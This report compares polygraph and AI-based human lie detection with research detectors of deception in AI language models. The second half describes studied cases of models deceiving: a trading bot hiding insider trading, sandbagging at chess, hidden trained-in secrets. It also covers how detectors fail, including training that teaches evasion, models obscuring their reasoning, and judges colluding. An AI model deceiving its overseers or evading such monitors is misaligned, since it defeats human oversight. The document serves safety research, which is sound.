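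If AVATAR really were 85 per cent accurate for both liars and truthful people, and one traveller in 10,000 were dangerous, it would stop about 1,760 innocent travellers for every dangerous one it caught. It would also miss about one dangerous traveller in seven. The false alarms so outnumber the catches because dangerous travellers are rare, as the ten spies were in the 2003 report.

European law treats emotion recognition and lie detection differently. Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has banned AI that infers people's emotions from their biometric data in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act classes AI "polygraphs or similar tools" used by police, migration or border authorities as high-risk instead of banning them. These tools must meet requirements on data quality, accuracy and human oversight, and authorities may use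 them only where other European or national law allows it. The requirements were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

### EyeDetect and the Pentagon's new polygraph

EyeDetect, made by the Utah company Converus, has had more customers than any of the border systems. An infrared camera records small changes in a person's pupils and eye movements while they answer questions on a screen. The company assumes that lying takes more mental effort than telling the truth and that the effort shows in the eyes. FedEx in Panama and Uber in Mexico have used EyeDetect to screen drivers, and the credit agency Experian has used it to test staff in Colombia.

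Converus cites studies in which EyeDetect was about 85 per cent accurate, with samples of up to 150 people. That is respectable by the standards of laboratory polygraph research, so Bittle's word "flimsier" fits the face readers better than it fits EyeDetect. But most of the data came from one laboratory. Charles Honts, a psychologist on the company's advisory board, said in 2020 that he would be reluctant to use EyeDetect in the field until other researchers had replicated the results. The Intercept (2023) repeated his doubts and noted the wide range of uses the company was advertising.

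The American government has since paid for its own tests, which Biometric Update's *Eye-movement deception detection studied as part of Pentagon’s vetting modernization* traced through budget documents. The Pentagon's National Center for Credibility Assessment led the research, and by 2022 it was testing EyeDetect at the Defense Intelligence Agency, with mixed results. It then commissioned Oak Ridge National Laboratory to write a new scoring algorithm, while the University of Maryland and Texas A&M University took on field trials. Using outside scientists improves on the polygraph's early decades. But the centre also trains the intelligence agencies' polygraph examiners, so it lacks the independence that the National Research Council called for.

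In 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $30.3 million over five years to modernise the polygraph. The programme, called Polygraph+ or Polygraph Next, would use AI to score the results and "standoff sensing" to take bodily readings without attaching anything to the person. In *Pentagon seeks $30.3m for an AI lie detector to vet its staff*, Stanciuc (2026) reported that the request includes $6.42 million for 2027 and similar sums each year until 2031, and that Congress had not approved it by late September. The Pentagon intends to use the technology to vet staff and look for insider threats. The 2003 committee found the polygraph too inaccurate for this kind of screening.

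Two companies have been building prototypes since 2023. Presage Technologies measures heart and breathing rates with ordinary cameras, and Altec Research tracks head movement, skin temperature and the activity of pores in the face. According to DefenseScoop's *Defense Department moving to automate polygraph processes*, the original call for proposals required developers to validate their contactless sensors against the measures the Pentagon already uses. Passing that test would show that a camera can record a pulse as well as a cuff does, but not that the pulse reveals a lie.

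Katwala asked several researchers about the plan in September 2026, and *MIT Technology Review Reports Pentagon Seeks $30.3 Million for AI-Enhanced Lie Detector* (2026) summarises their replies. Sophie van der Zee of Erasmus University in Rotterdam said there is "still no Pinocchio's nose", and that people who know how a lie detector works can beat it. Marion Oswald, a law professor, feared that officials would use the new tools more as a psychological prop than as a scientific instrument. According to the Federation of American Scientists (2021), JASON, a group of scientists who advise the American government, once joked that a cardboard box wrapped in aluminium foil would do the same job as voice stress analysis for far less money. JASON also reviewed remote sensors, including radar, thermal cameras and eye tracking, and found most of them unproven for detecting deception and none of them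 mature.

The programme may have dropped some of its more ambitious AI methods. Presentation slides showed that, as of July 2026, the Pentagon was preparing AI tools to estimate trustworthiness from text, voices and faces. When a reporter asked about criticism of those plans, the agency responsible replied on 30 September that its current research did not include generative AI, facial-expression coding, micro-expressions or vocal analysis. It added that it would keep watching these technologies in case they became useful. Sternstein (2026), in *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?*, pointed out that the reply did not mention other models on the slides, which look for deceptive patterns in language. If the agency's statement is accurate, Polygraph+ has moved away from emotion recognition and closer to the traditional polygraph, and the 2003 findings apply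 to it almost directly.

### What better sensors and algorithms could improve

Machine learning could fix some of the polygraph's faults. In a later piece for the Big Issue, Katwala noted that the share of people who fail varies widely from one examiner to another. An algorithm would give the same recording the same score every time, and putting the questions on a screen would remove the influence of an examiner's manner. Software can also combine more signals than a person can. But an algorithm trained on examiners' past verdicts would copy their mistakes. If it were trained on confessions instead, its data would include few of the liars who passed the test and never confessed.

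More precise sensors help only if imprecise sensors are causing the errors. Suppose that the scores of liars and truthful people each follow a bell curve with the same spread, and that the AUROC is 0.86, the median in the laboratory polygraph studies. If sensor error accounts for a tenth of the variation within each group, a perfect sensor would raise the AUROC only to about 0.87. The remaining variation would come from the people themselves, because some liars are calm and some truthful people are nervous. Even if sensor error accounted for half the variation, a perfect sensor would raise the AUROC only to about 0.94. At that AUROC, with a threshold equally accurate for both groups, an agency with 9,990 loyal employees and ten spies would catch eight or nine spies and flag about 1,400 loyal employees.

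The Intercept quoted a defence of lie detectors that nobody could tell liars from truthful people at all unless certain bodily changes were correlated with deception. That is true, and the correlation explains why the polygraph beats chance. But screening requires a sign that honest people rarely show, and a bodily change can be correlated with deception and still be common among honest people. Mental effort, the basis of EyeDetect, may turn out to be a better sign than fear, but an honest employee trying to remember a conversation from four years ago is also making an effort.

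Katwala acknowledges that AI might discover a more specific sign of deception that no psychologist has thought of. Researchers would need to test any such sign on people unlike those in the training data, in real situations, and with independent knowledge of who had lied. Such a test is sometimes possible in business. Neuro-ID, an American company, scores online applicants partly by how they move the mouse, and in one case study it compared its scores for 20,000 applications with the frauds that later came to light. Fewer than half of the applicants with the worst scores turned out to be fraudulent. The client could see how often the software was wrong, whereas an agency that screens its staff for spies may wait decades to learn that someone who passed was guilty.

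## Do detectors of deception in AI models share the polygraph's weaknesses?

Researchers are also building lie detectors for AI models. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, may answer a plain question truthfully and then contradict itself when its instructions give it a reason to lie. Developers test models for such behaviour before release, but a model that deceives its testers could pass. Many of these researchers define lying as stating something the model believes to be false. They define its belief as the answer it gives consistently when nothing pressures it to lie.

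### How the detectors work

An activation probe checks a model's internal state for signs of deception. Each layer of the model represents every word, or piece of a word, as a long list of numbers called activations. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on Llama-3.3-70B, an openly available model from Meta. They told the model either to be honest or to be dishonest, and followed both instructions with the same statements of fact. They recorded the activations and used logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to weight each number so that the weighted sum tends to be high after the dishonest instruction and low after the honest one.

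To check a new response, they calculated this sum for each word, averaged the results, and flagged the response if the average exceeded a threshold. They set the threshold so that the probe flagged 1 per cent of ordinary chat responses unrelated to deception. They then tested the probe on more realistic cases, including one in which Llama plays a trading bot that acts on an insider tip and hides this from its boss. The AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999, and the probe caught 95 to 99 per cent of the deceptive responses. The researchers still considered this insufficient as "a robust defence against deception".

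One reader of their online summary commented, "we invented a polygraph for AI!" The reader called the remark "probably not very useful" and did not explain whether it was a warning or a compliment. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, nearly make the same comparison but do not name the polygraph. They observe that interrogation works on people, to the extent that it works, because liars are more likely to feel stress, although stress "is not a prerequisite for lying". Otherwise, this report makes the comparison itself, by setting studies of AI detectors beside the 2003 findings on the polygraph.

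A behavioural detector uses only what the model writes. Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *How to Catch an AI Liar*, built one from 48 fixed yes-or-no questions. After the model made a statement that might be a lie, they asked it one question, then reset the conversation to that point before asking the next. Some questions were about lying ("Does it sometimes feel good to lie?"), some were about unrelated facts, and some were nonsense. Logistic regression then used the answers to estimate the probability that the statement was a lie.

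This detector was trained on lies that GPT-3.5 had been instructed to tell, and it was almost perfect on new topics. Its AUROC fell to 0.76 when the model played characters with a motive to lie, such as a salesman selling an unhealthy breed of dog. When the model agreed with a user's wrong suggestion, the AUROC was 0.42, which is worse than guessing, though it rose to 0.74 when the detector used the model's probabilities of answering yes and no instead of its actual answers. The researchers could not explain why the nonsense questions worked. A simpler behavioural method is to show the conversation to another model, called a judge, and ask whether the first model lied. If the first model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the judge can read that too.

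### What do the probes measure?

The National Research Council's main scientific objection to the polygraph was that other states of mind produce the same reactions as lying. Some activation probes have a similar fault. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested the suspicion that probes trained on honest and dishonest instructions might detect whether the model is following instructions. It compared two answers to a request for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets: a correct answer in the wrong brackets, "(13)", and a wrong answer in the right brackets, "[11]". Every existing probe but one scored between 0.03 and 0.39 on such pairs, which means they usually rated the wrong answer as more truthful. The exception had ranked answers backwards on other tests.

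They also had models play 15 characters with false beliefs, among them a flat-earther and a medieval physician. Most probes separated the characters' false answers from the ordinary assistant's true ones fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.94. But only the false answers followed an instruction to play a character, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction. When the researchers placed both answers after the same instruction, two of the better probes fell below 0.5. It is debatable whether a model that plays a flat-earther on request is lying, so this failure matters less than the one with the brackets.

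The same team then built a probe whose training examples included instructions to give the wrong answer, so that obeying no longer always meant answering truthfully. It scored 0.976 on the harder version of the character test and perfectly on the bracket test, as it was designed to do. Polygraph researchers never managed a comparable fix. But the team expects to find more such confusions, and a rival probe that passed all the team's special tests on a newer model scored only 0.17 on the character test.

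The wording of a reply can also mislead a probe. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) examined lies that models told in response to hazardous questions. On Llama, 125 of the 139 lies were denials of knowing the answer. Flagging every reply that denied knowledge gave an AUROC of 0.916 without examining the model's internals. The researchers also built probes from recordings of models playing honest and deceptive characters. When they compared only false and honest denials with identical wording, the main probes did no better than probes pointing in random directions on two of the four models.

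Al Zami's team built a probe that did better. They wrote the same denial after questions the model could answer and questions nobody could answer, then compared the model's activations in the two cases. The resulting probe could tell false denials from identical honest ones on two models, and narrowly on a third. So a model's activations can carry information about its knowledge that isn't in its output, even if many probes detect something else.

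In *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), the deception team at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, expects deception to leave a signal of its own, because a model can keep up a consistent false story only if it represents both the truth and the fact that it is hiding the truth. That is a reason to look for a general signal, but it doesn't establish that one exists. Smith and colleagues compare deception to a chess program's habit of playing discovered attacks. An opponent can see the pattern, but the program may find each move through a general search, without any internal representation of "discovered attack". In *No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability*, Boxo argues that people who use detection tools without understanding the mechanism only postpone the work of understanding it until they have to validate the tools. The polygraph's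 builders never did that work, which is what the 2003 committee meant by the lack of construct validity.

### Was it a lie?

To validate a deception detector, researchers need test cases in which they already know who is being deceptive. Polygraph researchers can create these with mock-crime experiments, because they know who took the money. This can be harder with AI models, because researchers may know every word a model wrote and still not know whether it was trying to deceive.

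Smith and colleagues care most about strategic deception, in which a system causes a false belief to bring about some outcome. They describe three other explanations for a false statement. The statement may be a reflex, as when developers train a model to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice. It may be role-play. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was asked to act as a secret service agent with a security breach to hide, it told the president that all was well, but it also wrote stage directions for itself ("I snap to attention"), as if it were writing fiction. Finally, the instructions may have changed what the model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to convince it otherwise.

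This uncertainty affects the data. For *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 examples from eight families of models. They asked each question neutrally to record the model's belief, asked it again under pressure, and treated a contradiction as a possible lie. GPT-5 then reviewed the cases with all the background information and changed about a quarter of the labels. The researchers compared GPT-5's judgements with a person's on only about ten cases of each type, and the two agreed on 60 to 100 per cent of them. They find it "difficult to trust even our best labels".

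In one of their settings, a star marks a wrong answer, and the model picks that answer and justifies it without mentioning the star. They label this a lie about the model's reasoning, but concede that the part of the process that writes the explanation may have no access to the reason for the choice, in which case the model isn't hiding anything.

Field studies of the polygraph often relied on confessions prompted by the test to establish who had lied, so the test influenced the labels used to judge its accuracy. AI researchers can avoid this problem by labeling their cases before they run a detector. But they can confirm that a model secretly believes something only if the belief shows up somewhere, such as in its written reasoning. A model that never reveals the belief would be left out of their tests, like the liars who never confessed in the polygraph studies.

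### New kinds of lie

The National Research Council doubted that polygraph results from students who had committed mock crimes would hold for spies. AI researchers have been able to test directly whether detectors trained on some kinds of lie work on others, and most did badly. Hopkins and colleagues trained Google's Gemma 3 model to say whether it had lied. The model's AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie in its training data, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other types, barely better than asking the untrained model. Whether a detector worked on a new kind of lie depended on how closely it resembled the training examples on the surface. A detector trained on one kind of false claim of inability worked on a model that played chess badly on purpose, but detectors trained on lies about facts did not work on role-play.

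Alan Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026) compared lies that models told on instruction with lies that researchers had trained into them. They tested two activation probes, a method based on the probabilities of a model's answers to unrelated questions, and a judge that read the model's written reasoning. Across 31 models prompted to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. The team then trained 13 models to hide something they knew, such as the user's gender. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores 0.5. For the three detectors that did not read the reasoning, the median fell from 0.81–0.85 to 0.50–0.65. The judge still scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the team had used the written reasoning to confirm what these models believed.

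Other probes have also worked well in one setting and failed in another. In early work, Anthropic reported AUROCs above 0.99 for very simple probes on models it had trained to behave harmfully when a hidden trigger appeared. A probe of this type scored 0.55 when von Klinski's team tried it on role-played falsehoods. EleutherAI, a research group that entered a lie-detection contest in July 2026, tested five probes on a wide range of datasets. Each probe did very well on at least one dataset but ranked lies as more honest than truths on at least one other.

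A detector may also miss deception that involves no false statement. In an American perjury case, a lawyer asked a Mr Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He replied, "The company had an account there for about six months, in Zurich." That was true, but he had also had personal accounts. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) tested probes on three small models, using honest, false and misleading answers to 97 questions. Basic probes flagged 79 to 84 per cent of the false answers, 47 to 57 per cent of the misleading ones and 18 to 28 per cent of the honest ones. Probes trained on questions with answers, instead of isolated statements, flagged 64 to 83 per cent of the misleading answers and fewer honest ones.

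The polygraph does not obviously share this blind spot, since a misleading answer might make a person as nervous as a false one. In AI, the blind spot may become more important. EleutherAI warns that models carrying out long tasks may deceive by leaving things out or slanting a report, and that researchers find such cases hard even to label.

People can learn to beat the polygraph, and training might likewise teach a model to beat a lie detector. *Avoiding AI Deception* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) found that using a lie detector during training can make a model either more honest or better at evading detection. Honesty was more likely when the detector caught most lies and the training kept the model close to an honest original. A follow-up, *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, reports that undetected deception fell as models grew larger. Detectors that rely on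 a model's written reasoning may be more vulnerable. Smith and colleagues warn that rewarding a model based on what it writes in its reasoning could lead it to obscure that reasoning, and these detectors might then miss the deception.

### A million responses

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms when deception is rare, as in the example of the ten spies. Suppose a developer checks a million responses, 100 of them deceptive, with a detector that catches 95 per cent of deceptive responses and flags 1 per cent of honest ones. It would catch 95 deceptive responses, miss five, and raise 9,999 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct.

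Those error rates are close to those Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported, and they may be optimistic. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues measured their 1 per cent false-alarm rate on ordinary chat. Their probe reacted more to text related to deception, and it sometimes flagged a model that was honestly confessing to an earlier lie. Al Zami and colleagues used a stricter standard, setting each detector's threshold to flag 1 per cent of the honest answers in the same dataset as the lies. None of the six detectors they tested this way caught more than 47 per cent of the lies on any of four models. In the illustration, such a detector would catch at most 47 lies and raise the same 9,999 false alarms.

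Detectors' AUROCs for unfamiliar lies are 0.70 to 0.75. If the scores of lies and honest answers follow bell curves with the same spread, a detector in that range catches only 6 to 9 per cent of lies when it flags 1 per cent of honest answers.

### What researchers can do with a model but not with a person

Detectors of deception in AI models differ from the polygraph in several ways, mostly to their advantage. A polygraph records a few signals at the body's surface, whereas researchers with access to a model can record every number it computes. They still have to interpret the recording, and FAR.AI's team accepts that a probe can lose information or track the wrong feature. But a complete recording removes the doubt about whether a relevant signal went unrecorded, and it lets other researchers test a new theory on exactly the same data.

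Researchers can also repeat an examination of a model under identical conditions, whereas a person remembers the last question and may grow tired or alarmed. Pacchiardi and colleagues reset the conversation after each of their questions, so earlier questions could not affect the model's later answers. Researchers can also change one word of the instructions and see whether the lie disappears, which Smith and colleagues propose as a way to distinguish strategic lies from reflexive ones.

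Researchers can check a model's knowledge more easily than an examiner can check a suspect's. EleutherAI asked Gemma several hundred trivia questions five times each and kept 60 that it always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong. They then attached the same apology for not knowing the answer to all 120 questions, which made it false for the first group and true for the second. Three judge models told the two groups apart with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. Since the replies were identical, the judges seem to have used their own knowledge to guess which answers Gemma knew. That helps on trivia, but it would not help with information that only one model has. EleutherAI could find this weakness because they had good evidence of which denials were false.

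Some of the best results come from large models that only read the conversation. In the Hopkins study, Qwen3-235B reached AUROCs of 0.98 to 0.99 with no special training, far above the polygraph's laboratory median of 0.86. However, some of the lies were easy to spot, and GPT-5 had assigned the labels by reading much the same material, so the scores partly measure agreement between two models. On the same bell-curve assumption as before, a detector this good would catch about 72 to 83 per cent of lies while flagging 1 per cent of honest answers. It would still raise 9,999 false alarms in the illustration.

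FAR.AI's team argues that reading a model's text will not be enough, because a model that always denies a secret goal may leave no evidence of it in what it writes. It trained a model to slip the word "incidentally" into its answers about physics and to admit this only to someone with a password. The team also points out that a judge might collude with the model it is checking, while a probe has no goals to appeal to. So far, looking inside the model has had only a small practical advantage. Adding internal signals to EleutherAI's best text-based method raised its score in the contest from 0.926 to 0.945.

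False alarms also do less harm. An unresolved polygraph test could stall a CIA officer's career, but a flagged response may only take time to check. A developer can also run a second detector, whereas the polygraph's users had no comparable second instrument. In the illustration, if a second detector had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently of the first, running it on the 10,094 flagged responses would keep about 90 of the 95 deceptive ones and only about 100 of the 9,999 honest ones. Nearly half of the remaining flags would then be correct. But if the detectors share a weakness, such as reacting to the wording of a reply, they will flag many of the same honest responses, and the second will remove few of them.
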